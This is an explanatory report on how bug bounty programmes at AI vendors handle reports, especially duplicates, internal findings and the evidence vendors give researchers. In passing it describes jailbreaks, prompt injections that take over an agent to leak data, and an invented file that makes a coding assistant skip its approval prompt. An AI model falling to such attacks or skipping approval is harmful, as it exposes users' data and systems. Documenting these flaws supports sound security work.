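# Bug bounties for AI systems: duplicate reports, internal findings and the treatment of outside researchers

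## How a bug bounty handles a report, from submission to closure

A bug bounty programme is a company's standing offer to pay outsiders who find security flaws in its products and report them privately. Companies that build AI systems run such programmes for their chatbots and coding assistants, and for the accounts and servers behind them. They generally pay only the first person to report a flaw and tell anyone who reports it later that the report is a duplicate. Sometimes another outsider found the flaw first, and sometimes the company says its own staff or tools had already found it, which the outsider usually has no way to check.

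Most programmes involve three parties. The vendor, the company whose product is being tested, runs the programme. It wants to hear about flaws before attackers use them, keep the details quiet until it has shipped a fix, and avoid paying for information it already has. The researcher is an outsider who looks for flaws and wants money, public credit and a track record. Often a platform, a company such as HackerOne, Bugcrowd or Intigriti, sits between them and processes reports for many vendors. Vendors pay the platform largely for access to researchers, so a platform that let vendors treat researchers badly would soon have fewer researchers to offer.

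According to Windows Central's *Microsoft pays security researchers $20M following AI-backed surge in bug reports*, Microsoft paid a record $20 million to 562 researchers in 64 countries, up from $17 million to 344 researchers the year before. The average per researcher fell from about $49,000 to about $36,000.

A vulnerability disclosure programme (VDP) is also a channel for reporting flaws, but it normally pays nothing. It gives the researcher an address, a procedure and usually a promise of no legal action. If a vendor runs both a VDP and a bounty, whether the researcher is paid may depend on which one they report to. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, ran both until May, when it closed its VDP to new reports and sent researchers to its bounty instead (Anthropic, 2026).

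### One report, step by step

In an invented example, a vendor sells an AI coding assistant that asks for the user's approval before it runs a command on their computer. A researcher finds that a certain file in a project folder makes the assistant run a command without asking. An attacker could plant such a file in a public code repository and wait for somebody to open it. The vendor uses HackerOne and pays for its triage service. Triage is the first assessment of whether a reported flaw is real, new and in scope, and how severe it is.

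The researcher first writes up the flaw. Anthropic, whose bounty covers a coding assistant, asks for one flaw per report, steps its staff can reproduce, and a proof of concept showing that the attack works. Researchers must also register test accounts under their HackerOne email alias and include their HackerOne name in their web requests.

The proof of concept matters more now because language models have made it easy to write a plausible report of a flaw that does not exist. Hale reported in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* (2026) that GitHub split its bounty into a public and a private scheme after receiving many such AI-generated reports. According to Markovic's *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (2026), Google went further in October 2026 and stopped taking reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source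 programme. The freeze did not apply to Google's separate programme for AI products.

HackerOne's *Report States* gives a newly submitted report the status "New". A HackerOne analyst then tries to reproduce the attack. In HackerOne's *The View from the Other Side*, an analyst describes the job as filtering out reports classed as informative, duplicate or not applicable and passing the valid ones to the vendor. An employee of the platform can therefore close a report before anyone at the vendor has seen it. Intigriti's *Submission states & close reasons* gives triage staff the same power in the programmes Intigriti manages. If the analyst cannot reproduce the attack, the status becomes "Needs More Info", and after 30 days in that state the report closes automatically, without affecting the researcher's standing.

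If the attack works, the analyst moves the report to "Pending Program Review". The vendor then makes the decision and can still change both the severity and the outcome. Researchers see little of this stage. GitLab, which makes software for storing and building code, is unusual in publishing its internal instructions. Under its *HackerOne Process*, an engineer on weekly rotation picks up the report, usually trusts HackerOne's validation, and repeats the test only if the impact or severity is unclear. The engineer then searches HackerOne and GitLab's own issue tracker for earlier records.

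GitLab's engineers handle the most severe new reports first, then close duplicates and invalid reports, then work through the rest from oldest to newest. A duplicate can therefore be closed within days while an older, valid report is still waiting. This puzzles researchers, and GitLab keeps a stock reply for those who ask about it.

If the vendor accepts the flaw as real and new, the report's status becomes "Triaged". At GitLab, the engineer then scores the severity, copies the report into the issue tracker, sets a due date for the repair and alerts the managers responsible for the feature. The vendor may pay part of the bounty at this point. HackerOne warns that in rare cases a vendor will reclassify a triaged report as duplicate or informative after further review. Otherwise, the vendor repairs the product, may ask the researcher to test the repair, and closes the report.

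On HackerOne, each way of closing a report has its own effect on the researcher's reputation, a running score that can influence invitations to private programmes.

| Final state | What it would mean for the coding-assistant report | Change in reputation |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved | The vendor has repaired the assistant and the file no longer triggers a command | +7 |
| Informative | The description is accurate, but the vendor sees nothing it has to act on | None |
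| Duplicate | Someone had already reported the flaw, or the vendor already knew of it | Depends on the original report: +2 if resolved, none if informative, −5 if not applicable |
| Not applicable | Nobody can reproduce the behaviour, or the researcher has shown no security consequence | −5 |
| Spam | The text is incomprehensible, abusive or an advertisement | −10 |

Whether a report is closed as "informative" depends as much on the vendor's policy as on the technical details. Anthropic, for example, does not count it as a vulnerability if a user switches on the mode in which Claude Code, its coding assistant, edits files without asking, and another program then executes one of those files. It holds the user responsible. Vendors also use "informative" for flaws they have publicly listed as known issues. If a vendor knows about a flaw but has not listed it, it closes the report as a "duplicate".

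Throughout the process, the researcher can read her report's status and the messages addressed to her, but not the comments that the vendor's staff mark as internal. At GitLab, these include the first severity calculation. If her report is closed as a duplicate, the vendor decides how much she can see of the original. HackerOne's *Duplicate Reports* says the vendor can either add her to the original report, where she sees its full contents and all the comments visible to its author, or only tell her the report's number. By default, GitLab does not add her but gives her a link to its own issue, which it makes public 90 days after releasing the patch.

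### Which AI vendors run programmes, and for what

Anthropic takes reports of ordinary security flaws through HackerOne, and OpenAI takes them through Bugcrowd. OpenAI rewarded reports of 409 vulnerabilities through Bugcrowd between April 2023 and March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*.

Google and Microsoft receive reports without using a bug bounty platform. Under Microsoft's *Bounty Program Guidelines*, last updated on 20 November 2026, researchers submit reports through the Microsoft Security Response Center's portal. Microsoft's engineers reproduce and assess the flaw, typically in two weeks, and a bounty team then decides on the award. Intigriti is involved only at the end, as a payment provider. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* offers between $250 and $30,000 for flaws in the consumer version of its assistant.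 A separate programme covers Microsoft 365 Copilot, which researchers test with a work or school account.

All four vendors distinguish software flaws from undesired model behaviour. A server that lets one customer read another's conversations has a software flaw. A chatbot that explains how to make a weapon after a cleverly worded request has a behaviour problem. The wording that gets it past its safety rules is called a jailbreak. On its Bugcrowd page in 2024, OpenAI said it excluded jailbreaks from its bounty because model safety issues are "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". A bounty pays for defects that can each be removed with a single repair, which is often impossible for a jailbreak.

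Vendors' bounties differ in what they cover. Anthropic excludes jailbreaks, harmful output and hallucinations from its main bounty. Its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, also on HackerOne, pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of harmful questions. Researchers have to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement.

In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a middle category with a public Safety Bug Bounty. It covers, among other things, attacks that use planted text to take over a user's AI agent and make it leak data, provided they work at least half the time. OpenAI's staff may move a report between the safety and security programmes. Both programmes still exclude jailbreaks. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned an earlier campaign for universal jailbreaks in biology into a continuing private programme and raised the reward to $50,000.

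Google opened its AI Vulnerability Reward Program in October 2025. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that Google sorts prompt attacks into four categories and accepts three of them, sending only violations of its content rules elsewhere. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* describes the exclusions more broadly, listing jailbreaks, alignment issues and prompt injections (hostile instructions hidden in material that a model reads) as out of scope. Microsoft rejects prompt injections that have no security impact on anyone except the attacker. It takes content complaints through the same portal, under the heading "AI derived harm", but pays no bounty for them.

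The invented report describes a software flaw if the assistant's program code fails to check the file. If the model instead follows an instruction in the file, the attack is a prompt injection, and how the report is handled depends on the vendor's scope rules. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, consulted 49 experts, and found that many AI researchers did not know that OpenAI's and Anthropic's channels existed or which one applied to a given flaw.

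### HackerOne's two rule documents

HackerOne publishes two sets of rules for vendors, and one is much more binding than the other. The *Detailed Platform Standards* apply by default, but a vendor can decline them in its settings or write exceptions on its own policy page, which take precedence. HackerOne discourages exceptions and asks vendors to give reasons for them. The standards deal mainly with severity and payment. For example, if someone finds a way around a finished repair, the vendor should treat the bypass as a new flaw and pay for it. The public record of Anthropic's policy of 7 May 2026 lists no exclusions from the standards, so Anthropic appears to accept them all, subject to its own written rules.

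HackerOne's 2026 *Bug Bounty Maturity Framework* sorts recommended practices into three tiers: Baseline, Competitive and Exemplary. HackerOne compiled them from a year of feedback from its advisory boards and does not enforce them. The Baseline tier includes a reply from a person within three business days, and an automatic acknowledgement does not count.

HackerOne also advises vendors to close a report as an internal duplicate only if they can show that they already knew of the flaw. The Platform Standards, which apply by default, do not require this.

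### External and internal duplicates

HackerOne's definition of the duplicate state covers both flaws that somebody has already reported and flaws "previously known by the customer team". The researcher sees the same label in either case, although different parties hold the evidence that the flaw was already known.

A report is an external duplicate if another researcher reported the same flaw earlier. When a programme runs through a platform, the platform holds both reports with their dates, which show which came first, and the vendor can cite the earlier report by number. People can still dispute whether the two reports describe the same flaw. The usual test is whether one fix would resolve both. Google and Microsoft receive reports directly, so they alone hold the records even for external duplicates.

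A report is an internal duplicate when the vendor's own staff, contractors or tools have already recorded the problem, for example in an issue tracker ticket or a security test report. The platform's analyst normally has no access to that record and so cannot spot the overlap, which means the closure tends to come late. In the invented case, the analyst reproduces the attack and passes the report on as valid. A week later, the vendor's engineer closes it as a duplicate of a ticket that neither the analyst nor the researcher has seen.

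Platforms could ask vendors for more evidence that a report is a duplicate. HackenProof, a smaller platform, counts a flaw first found on another platform as a duplicate if the vendor has given HackenProof's triage team evidence of the earlier finding. The researcher may still not see that evidence, but at least the triage team, which is outside the vendor, has seen it.

A program can also close a report as a duplicate when the earlier record describes a different trick. In its May 2026 policy, Anthropic said it was working on a broad fix for bypasses of Claude Code's permission prompt, the step at which a user approves a command. It still welcomed reports of new bypasses, but warned that it would probably close them as duplicates if the fix was going to cover them. Anthropic could have closed a report like the invented one for this reason if it had been sent that month.

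## How two reports are judged to describe the same flaw

Anthropic's warning about permission-prompt bypasses relied on the same-fix test, which most programmes apply to much smaller cases. In *Duplicate, related or known vulnerability reports*, a help article for Intigriti's customers, Anderson tells vendors who are in doubt to ask whether the fix for the first report would also have fixed the second. HackerOne advises vendors to publish their approach and offers sample wording that treats reports as duplicates if "the same code fix would resolve both issues".

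To apply the test, an engineer first identifies the fault in the code behind each report, as distinct from its effect. "The function that loads a project's settings never checks whether the user trusts the project" describes a fault, while "An attacker can run commands on the user's computer" describes an effect that dozens of unrelated faults could produce. The engineer then works out what change would repair the first fault and whether the second attack would still work afterwards. Finally, the engineer checks for separate code paths, because two attacks that look identical from outside can run through two copies of the same logic, and repairing one copy then leaves the other vulnerable.

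### Three worked examples

Suppose the invented coding assistant reads a settings file in the project folder, and one field of that file can hold a command. One researcher plants a command that deletes a document, and another plants one that uploads the user's passwords. The payloads (the text the attacker supplies) differ, but both go into the same field and get through because of the same missing check, so the second report is a duplicate. HackerOne's sample policy also treats different payloads against one parameter (a named slot for input) as duplicates, and treats different parameters as separate issues.

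The next example, HackerOne's own, involves two endpoints, which are addresses where a web service accepts requests. One researcher reads another user's profile through an endpoint ending in "/profile", and a second reads documents through one ending in "/documents". Both requests should have gone through a single check that the user owns the data, but neither did. The vendor can add the check once for all the endpoints in the group, so the second report is a duplicate. If each endpoint needed a separate fix, the reports would describe two flaws by the standard in Anderson's article.

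HackerOne is not consistent about this. Its *Agentic Duplicate Detection*, which describes software that suggests matches between reports, gives the example of two reports of SQL injection, a flaw that lets an attacker insert database commands through an input field. If the reports affect different endpoints, HackerOne says they are not duplicates "even if the root cause (inadequate input validation) is the same". The two pages can be reconciled if "root cause" has two meanings. Inadequate input validation is a kind of mistake that programmers can make separately in many places, while the missing ownership check is a single gap in one place. Still, a vendor that wanted to close the second report and a researcher who wanted to be paid for it could each cite a HackerOne page in support.

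Suppose the assistant comes as a command-line tool and as an extension for a code editor, and two teams wrote separate code for loading settings but left out the same check. Fixing the tool doesn't fix the extension, so there are two flaws. HackerOne lists separate product lines as a reason to pay a later report in full even when the vendor already knows the pattern. But if both products load settings through a shared library, there is one flaw, because a single fix is enough even though the vendor has to ship it twice. A researcher who can only test the products from outside may be unable to tell which case applies.

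Parameters, endpoints and products only approximate code paths, so counting them can overstate or understate the number of separate flaws. Bugcrowd's *Introduction to Bug Bounty Duplicates* describes 15 reports of cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an attacker's script run in another visitor's browser. The reports cover many pages but only three parameters. Bugcrowd would usually pay for three flaws, because one function tends to handle a given parameter wherever it appears. Sometimes different pages handle the same parameter differently, which means there are more than three flaws. If the site prints the whole page address back onto the page, every parameter leads to the same function, even one the researcher makes up, and Bugcrowd would pay once. Bugcrowd advises looking at where the injected text reappears on the page.

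### Systemic flaws

A systemic flaw is one kind of mistake repeated across similar parts of a product. HackerOne's standard is to pay the first three reports of such a flaw in full, then give a single discretionary bonus for the rest. Its example is insecure direct object references, which let a user reach somebody else's record by changing an identifier in a request.

In HackerOne's first case, a researcher sends four reports about one administration endpoint. Each concerns a different parameter, and fixing it requires changing a different line of code. The application is large, and the researcher has to work to find the four unprotected parameters among many. HackerOne does not consider this systemic, and the vendor pays four full bounties. In the second case, a researcher sends seven reports about a small application in which a significant share of the parameters have the flaw. The vendor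 pays for three and adds a bonus.

At a hypothetical $1,000 a report, the first researcher earns $4,000 and the second earns $3,000 plus whatever the vendor chooses to add, so the second may well be paid less despite finding more flaws. HackerOne reasons that once a vendor knows the pattern, further instances are trivial to find and teach the vendor little. This reasoning differs from the same-fix test. HackerOne calls the seven flaws systemic because of how much of the application they affect, and does not say whether they need one repair or seven.

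A later report can still earn a full bounty if it changes how the vendor must fix the flaw, for instance because the flaw also occurs in code with different logic. A researcher who identifies all or most of the affected places may get a single bonus for them together. When several people report parts of the same problem, HackerOne asks vendors to divide the bounty according to who reported first, how much each report revealed about the extent of the problem, and how thoroughly it covered the affected areas.

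Bugcrowd's rule is closer to counting repairs. It would pay separately for ten SQL injection flaws scattered across an application, since fixing one would leave nine. If a site has no protection against forged requests on any of its 50 pages, switching on the protection will often cover every page at once, and in that case Bugcrowd pays for the first report and closes the other 49 as duplicates. If only five of the 50 pages lacked the protection, it would pay for five reports. HackerOne's rule would probably give a researcher three bounties and a bonus for the 50 unprotected pages, and could give fewer than ten bounties for the SQL injection flaws.

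According to Anderson, vendors that use Intigriti can also take a whole class of flaw out of scope while they repair a structural problem, then bring it back. Reports that arrived before the change remain valid, and the vendor judges them by the ordinary test.

### Bypasses and chains

Bugcrowd and Intigriti have rules similar to HackerOne's, which counts a bypass of a finished repair as a new flaw. Under Bugcrowd's *Assigning Submission Statuses*, a vendor cannot close a report as a duplicate of one it has already marked resolved. Intigriti's *Handling submissions* treats a finding reported again after the first report is resolved as a new vulnerability. These rules follow from the same-fix test, because if the second attack still works after the vendor has shipped the fix, the vendor can see that one repair did not stop both.

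HackerOne gives the example of a path traversal flaw, which lets an attacker reach files outside the folder a program is supposed to serve. The vendor repairs it and resolves the report. A month later the researcher finds a different payload with the same result, and the vendor pays a new bounty. If the researcher had sent that payload before the repair, it would have been a duplicate. Researchers therefore have a reason to hold payloads back. HackerOne forbids this and suggests that vendors pay a bonus to researchers who include known bypasses in their first report.

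In another of HackerOne's examples, a vendor stops a cross-site scripting attack with a web application firewall, which rejects suspicious requests before they reach the application, but leaves the faulty code in place. When the researcher gets a new payload past the firewall, the vendor pays the same bounty again. Bugcrowd refuses to count such a filter as "one fix", because otherwise a vendor could block quotation marks across its whole site and declare ten SQL injection flaws to be one.

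A repaired flaw can also come back, perhaps because a later code change undid the repair. Engineers call this a regression, and HackerOne recommends paying for it at the severity of the original. If the vendor resolved the original "some time ago", HackerOne's matching software is supposed to flag the new report for investigation, not suggest closing it. But the same page defines duplicates to include flaws that the vendor "recently addressed", without giving a number of days. A report of a bypass submitted the week after a repair might be suggested as a duplicate, even though the platform standards treat the bypass as a new flaw.

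The same-fix test is harder to apply to chains, in which a researcher combines several flaws into one attack. HackerOne describes a vendor that already knows about an open redirect, a link on its site that can forward visitors to any address an attacker chooses. A researcher then finds a way to make the vendor's server send requests on an attacker's behalf, but it may work only with the redirect. Fixing the redirect could stop the whole attack, so on a strict reading of the test the new report is a duplicate. HackerOne instead tells vendors to value a chain by its overall impact, even if it contains a known or out-of-scope flaw. Under its guidance, the vendor should pay for the server flaw at its full severity and reassess the redirect. The vendor does not have to pay for the redirect separately, though HackerOne says "any top-tier program" would go back and reward the person who reported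 it.

### When the answer depends on the vendor's repair

An engineer who closes a report as a duplicate is often predicting that a single repair, not yet written, will fix the problems in both reports. The vendor decides how broad that repair will be. If four parameters lack the same check, for example, the vendor can add the check to each one separately, which implies four flaws, or rebuild the code so that all four go through a single checked function, which arguably implies one. The broader repair is often better engineering, and it also costs less in bounties. If a researcher suspects that the vendor chose its description of the flaw to save money, the suspicion is hard to prove, and hard to disprove even if the vendor acted in good faith.

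HackerOne allows the duplicate label where "a single fix/deployment resolves multiple submissions", provided there is one underlying issue. That condition matters because a single software release can contain dozens of unrelated repairs. However, the underlying issue could be described so broadly that it covers almost anything. For example, if the issue is that a model obeys text it should not trust, then every prompt injection against that model counts as the same flaw.

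Nitu's *AI Scales Bug Bounty Reports. Product Knowledge Scales Triage* describes a stricter rule used at the software company Splunk. Nitu built an AI tool that proposes verdicts on incoming reports, and it may propose "duplicate" only with proof that both reports have the same root cause and affect the same operation. If the proof is missing or contradictory, the case stays open. Under this rule, the profile and document reports in HackerOne's example might count as two flaws, since the attacker reaches a different operation in each.

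The first check for duplicates is often quick. Pearson and Russchen report in *Cut the Noise, Keep the Signal* that HackerOne's software cut the median time for this check from 94 seconds to 62. That leaves little time to read source code, which the platform's analysts may not have anyway, so they are presumably comparing what the two reporters wrote: the type of flaw, the endpoint, the steps of the attack and the proposed cause. Pearson and Russchen put the accuracy of the software's suggestions at between 80% and 95%. The person who makes the final decision has to check them carefully, because even at 95%, one suggestion in twenty is wrong.

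### What the second reporter learns about the original

A researcher can only contest a match if she knows something about the other report. HackerOne's Baseline advice is for the vendor to give her the original's submission date and a general description. Its sample message includes the report number, the date, the affected endpoint and the shared fault. In the Competitive tier, the vendor also explains which component the reports share and why one repair will fix both, which is enough detail that a researcher who knows the product could spot a mistake.

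Vendors have reasons to withhold parts of the original report. It may describe a flaw that is still open, and the second reporter, who already knows one way to exploit that flaw, could learn a worse one. HackerOne lets vendors limit the details they share if sharing them would betray the first reporter's trust or reveal sensitive information about the impact. Its documentation is again inconsistent on how much the second reporter sees. According to the page on matching software, the second reporter can view the linked original, but the instructions for closing duplicates let the vendor decide.

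Bugcrowd requires the vendor to say which submission a report duplicates. If the earlier record is in the vendor's own tracker, Bugcrowd wants to see evidence of it, but that evidence goes to the platform rather than the researcher. Anderson asks Intigriti's customers to be fair and explain the context, and warns that researchers who get no proper explanation may move to another programme. In *Achieve Success with Your Vulnerability Report*, Salesforce, which runs its own reward scheme, promises an explanation and, "if possible", general details of the earlier finding.

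Cantina, a platform that also runs bug-finding competitions, tells the second reporter much less. Rao writes in *My finding was marked Duplicate and I disagree*, a Cantina help page last changed in August 2026, that the platform does not disclose the original finding to researchers. Outside competitions, a researcher who disagrees can open a ticket if she has new proof; competitions can have their own escalation phase. Rao's examples of new proof are a different root cause, a different attack path, or a technical write-up that the original lacked. The researcher therefore has to show how her report differs from one she has never read. About all she can do is describe the flaw and the attack path precisely enough for Cantina's staff to compare the two reports.

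Immunefi, a platform for reporting flaws in cryptocurrency projects, lets researchers have a draft report reviewed before they submit it. The review includes an estimate of the risk that the report is a duplicate.

### What studies have measured

*From Reviewers' Lens* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), the largest recent study of how reviewers decide, is about whether reports are valid. It uses 9,942 publicly disclosed HackerOne reports from 316 programmes, of which vendors had accepted 8,542 and rejected 1,400. The researchers asked two general-purpose language models, GPT-5 and DeepSeek, to sort reports into valid and invalid without examples. They also trained RoBERTa, an older and much smaller model, on four fifths of the reports and tested all three models on the rest.

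| Model | Correct overall | Invalid reports it caught | Valid reports it accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82% | 28% | 91% |
| DeepSeek | 79% | 44% | 85% |
| RoBERTa, trained on the reports | 88% | 43% | 96% |

The overall scores overstate how well the models did, because about 86% of the reports were valid and accepting every report would have scored higher than both GPT-5 and DeepSeek. The models too often accepted invalid reports that were well written. They did better when given vendors' reasons for rejecting similar reports. For information disclosure reports, Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-5 the most similar earlier reports and the reasons for any rejections, and the share of invalid reports it caught rose from 29% to 86%. Giving it only the vendor's list of products in scope lowered its overall accuracy.

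Zheng and colleagues also looked at 259 pairs of very similar reports that had ended differently. The researcher with the higher reputation had the better outcome in 60% of the pairs, and the one with the lower reputation did in 25%. They take this as a sign that reviewers are more lenient with people they trust. They may be right, but reputation on HackerOne rises with every accepted report, which would produce some of the correlation by itself. Their main example also compares reports to two vendors about two different websites, so the different decisions could both have been right.

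More recent results from a vendor also suggest that product knowledge helps. Elastic's *Agents vs. agents* describes a triage system built on Claude and given rules about how Elastic's search software should behave. Its decisions matched those of the company's security engineers on 85% of 764 reports with known outcomes. On an earlier sample of 300 reports, agreement rose from 75% to 84% over five rounds of adding rules.

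Neither result measures how well a model or a person recognises duplicates. Elastic compared decisions to accept or reject reports. Zheng and colleagues told the models that "invalid" meant informative, not applicable or spam. Their paper gives duplicates one line in a list of reasons for rejection, and they excluded duplicates from the comparison of similar pairs.

Figures on how common duplicates are are scarce and rough. *Observations From an Online Security Competition and Its Implications on Crowdsourced Security* (2022) puts them at 30–40% of submissions to bug bounty programmes, but it gives this figure only as background to a study of something else, and it predates the present wave of AI-written reports. In Adventures in Nodeland's *Triaging the AI Horde* (2026), a maintainer of Node.js, a widely used open-source system for running JavaScript, describes handling 20 to 40 reports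 a week and usually receiving "3-5 duplicates". If that is also a weekly figure, duplicates make up between 8% and 25% of reports, but if it means three to five copies of each flaw, the share is far higher.

HackerOne has better data on duplicates but has published little of it. Lee, in *Navigating the AI Wave*, reports that the volume of submissions across the industry more than doubled after new AI models came out in February, and that duplication rose where several researchers ran AI scanners on the same open-source code. Lee gives no percentage for duplicates. The public page for HackerOne's *Security Research Report 2026* (2026) lists 92,194 valid reports and $89.1 million in bounties over the year to June 2026, but gives no figure for duplicates. Pearson and Russchen report that the matching software suggested at least one possible duplicate for 92% of the reports it processed. Many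 of those reports will have turned out to be new, so 92% is not the duplicate rate.

Any published duplicate rate would also depend on which reports were counted. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), a study of the Chromium and Firefox browsers, distinguishes duplicates in general from rediscoveries, in which different people reported the same flaw. If one person reports a flaw twice, the second report is a duplicate but not a rediscovery. In those browsers' records, the report treated as the original is usually, but not always, the earliest.

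## What counts as an internal finding and how a vendor can prove it

When a vendor closes a report as an internal duplicate and tells the researcher "we already knew about this," it could be referring to anything from a scanner alert that nobody has opened to a fix that users already have.

In the invented coding assistant, the code that loads a project's settings runs a command from a file without checking whether the user trusts the project. Suppose the vendor's records show the history below, and a researcher could report the flaw at any point in it.

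| Date | What happens at the vendor | What an outside report would add | What it would change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March | A scanner lists the settings loader among 3,000 possible problems, and nobody reads the entry | That the problem is real, and how to exploit it | Probably everything, since nobody is working on it |
| 16 March | An engineer opens a ticket: "settings loader may run untrusted commands" | A working attack and a sense of how bad it is | Often the ticket's priority |
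| 30 March | A colleague reproduces the attack | Perhaps a worse effect or another way in | Sometimes the priority |
| 6 April | The engineer starts writing the repair | Perhaps a case the planned repair would miss | Perhaps the design of the repair |
| 13 April | The engineer commits the repair to the code | Little, unless the attack still works on the new code | Little, unless the repair is incomplete |
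| 20 April | The vendor ships the repair | Nothing, unless the attack gets past it, which makes it a new flaw | Nothing, with the same exception |

By date alone, the vendor is first in every row, but a researcher who reports the flaw on 3 March is late only in a formal sense. The vendor has the flaw on file with 2,999 other entries, probably mostly false alarms, and no employee knows which ones are real. The researcher shows that this one is. The vendor can reply that it bought the scanner to find such flaws and would have reached the entry in time. That is reasonable if an engineer goes through the alerts every Monday, but not if the backlog goes back two years.

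An outside report of a flaw that an engineer has already confirmed usually adds little new information, but it can still change what the vendor does. The ticket's history is good evidence of this. If the ticket sat at low priority for weeks and became urgent the morning after the report arrived, the report probably contributed to the change. The vendor can check that history, but the researcher can't, and a closing message that gives only the ticket's date won't show her whether the priority changed.

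When a vendor pays only the first finder, how much each record contains doesn't affect who gets paid. *Proposal of a Novel Bug Bounty Implementation Using Gamification* (2020) describes how a later report can be more detailed and more useful to the vendor but still count as a duplicate, which discourages researchers from writing detailed reports. That paper is about two outside reports, but an engineer's one-line ticket may well contain less than even a rushed outside report. In its Competitive tier, however, HackerOne advises vendors to pay something for a duplicate that leads to "direct, actionable changes", such as an additional fix or a different repair date.

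### Rules on internal duplicates

Salesforce has one of the simplest rules. It treats a report as a duplicate, and pays no bounty, if another researcher has already submitted the flaw or Salesforce has already found it internally. Dune's *bug bounty*, which covers a service for analysing blockchain data, likewise excludes issues "internally identified by our team". Under either wording, a vendor could count the unread alert of 2 March as an internal finding.

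Intigriti also lets vendors close reports as internal duplicates, and Anderson asks them for an explanation but not for proof. Anderson also recommends giving Intigriti's triage team a list of known vulnerabilities in advance, so it can close matching reports itself. Without that list, the check for internal duplicates happens late in the process. When Grafana Labs (2024), which makes monitoring software, announced its partnership with Intigriti, it explained that the platform would first confirm that a report was in scope, reproducible and not a duplicate. Grafana Labs would then check whether it already knew about the problem.

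YesWeHack, another platform, checks each report against the programme's history, according to its *Scaling Bug Bounty triage in the AI era*. A ticket that the vendor never shared would not normally be in that history. YesWeHack does not appear to have published a rule on what the vendor must show in that case.

HackerOne's framework is the most explicit about proof, although vendors are free to ignore it. The evidence should include a clear timestamp and refer to the same root cause as the researcher's report. The vendor can choose a form that its own rules permit: a written statement with the ticket number and discovery date, a summary approved for outsiders, or a redacted screenshot. In HackerOne's Baseline example, the vendor tells the researcher that a penetration test found the issue, and includes the ticket number and date.

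In the Competitive tier, the vendor also explains the shared root cause, as it would for an external duplicate, and acknowledges that the researcher found the flaw independently. In HackerOne's example, a server should reject login tokens whose digital signature is wrong. The researcher got past the check by changing a token's header, and the vendor's staff had done it by changing its contents. Both attacks worked because the server did not validate signatures strictly, so one fix stops both.

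HackerOne does not discuss whether an unread alert counts as knowledge, but its advice on newly public flaws uses a later cut-off. It lets vendors refuse payment for issues "already under active internal remediation", which in the invented history would mean from 6 April onwards.

Bugcrowd defines a duplicate as an issue "previously known or identified", which sounds as broad as Salesforce's rule. But its main principle is "Touch the code (or make a change), pay the bug", which it explains as paying for any finding that causes the vendor to make a change. In the invented history, this would favour the researcher in early March, when nobody was working on the flaw, and the vendor in April, when the repair was under way. This is an extrapolation, because Bugcrowd's worked examples only compare researchers' reports with each other.

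OpenAI, which uses Bugcrowd, has similar wording. On its 2024 bounty page, OpenAI promised credit to the first person to report a unique vulnerability that "leads to a code or configuration change". ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty program* quotes the rules of OpenAI's newer safety bounty, whose stated goal is "to reward for bug fixes". Both phrases leave unclear what happens if OpenAI was already making the change.

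A large payment can now depend on whether a finding counts as internal. OpenAI's top payment has risen to $172,000 including bonuses, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*. The midpoints of the payment ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. OpenAI's engineers also use its own models to look for flaws, and in November OpenAI said it would bring researchers from an outside firm, Cathedral, into its next internal search. If those researchers find a flaw first, it presumably counts as internal even though nobody at OpenAI found it.

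Google uses a different label for internal findings. In the September 2025 version of Google's *Frequently asked questions*, "Duplicate" means that the same person or another outside researcher had already reported the issue. If Google found the flaw itself and is already working on it, it closes the report as "Won't fix", even though it is fixing the flaw. Requiring that work be under way helps researchers because, read literally, it means an unread alert would not be enough to close a report on this ground. Google explains why it closed the report and invites the researcher to reply if she thinks it made a mistake, but it does not promise to show her the internal record.

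Microsoft avoids most of this argument by paying for flaws it already knows about. It used to give outsiders 10% of the normal award for these flaws because it learned nothing new from the report. Microsoft (2019) then announced that the first outside reporter would receive the full award, since it is useful to know what outsiders can find. An attacker could also find a flaw that an outsider has found, which may be reason enough for a vendor to reconsider its priorities.

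The rule still appears in Microsoft's FAQ: if the company knows about an issue internally but has not released a fix, the first eligible outside report can still earn an award. In the invented history, a researcher could therefore be paid at any time before 20 April, and she could check whether a fix had come out. However, Microsoft typically pays nothing for publicly disclosed flaws that somebody has already reported to it or that the security community already knows about.

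In the bounty for its own products, Immunefi commits to publishing known issues or, at minimum, filing them privately as bug reports against itself. If it has done neither and an outside report is valid, it owes the researcher the full reward, even if it already knew about the flaw. The reward for a critical flaw in a smart contract, a program that holds and moves cryptocurrency, is between $10,000 and $50,000. Immunefi calls this policy Known Issue Assurance and says the aim is to make mediation more objective. Immunefi is both the vendor and the platform in this programme, but a vendor that filed its known issues on another company's platform would leave a dated copy with a third party.

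### What each kind of evidence establishes

To make a complete case, a vendor would need to show that its record predates the report and describes the same root cause, and that someone had understood it. Under a rule like Google's, it would also have to show that work had started. The usual kinds of evidence support different parts of this case, and they differ most in who can confirm the date.

A written statement is weak evidence because the researcher has only the vendor's word for it. But a ticket number and a date are better than a bare "known issue", because other facts could later show that they are false. For example, many trackers number their tickets in order. If a vendor has told one researcher that ticket 4,521 dates from August and another that ticket 4,400 dates from October, the vendor would need to explain the discrepancy.

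A redacted screenshot is weaker evidence than it looks, because anyone can change the text of a web page in their browser before taking a picture of it. A more ordinary problem is that a genuine ticket can have an old creation date and a new description. An engineer might open a ticket in August to "harden the settings loader", then paste in a researcher's attack in October. The screenshot would show the attack under the August date. The tracker's edit history would reveal the change, and a vendor could show that history to the platform's staff on a call without giving them a copy.

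A penetration-test report comes from a firm that the vendor hired to attack its product. The report normally has a date, a severity rating for each flaw and steps to reproduce it, so it is good evidence that somebody understood the problem. The firm can also confirm when it delivered the report. The firm wants to keep its customer happy, but lying about the date would risk its reputation to save the vendor one bounty. The report does not show whether the vendor acted on it.

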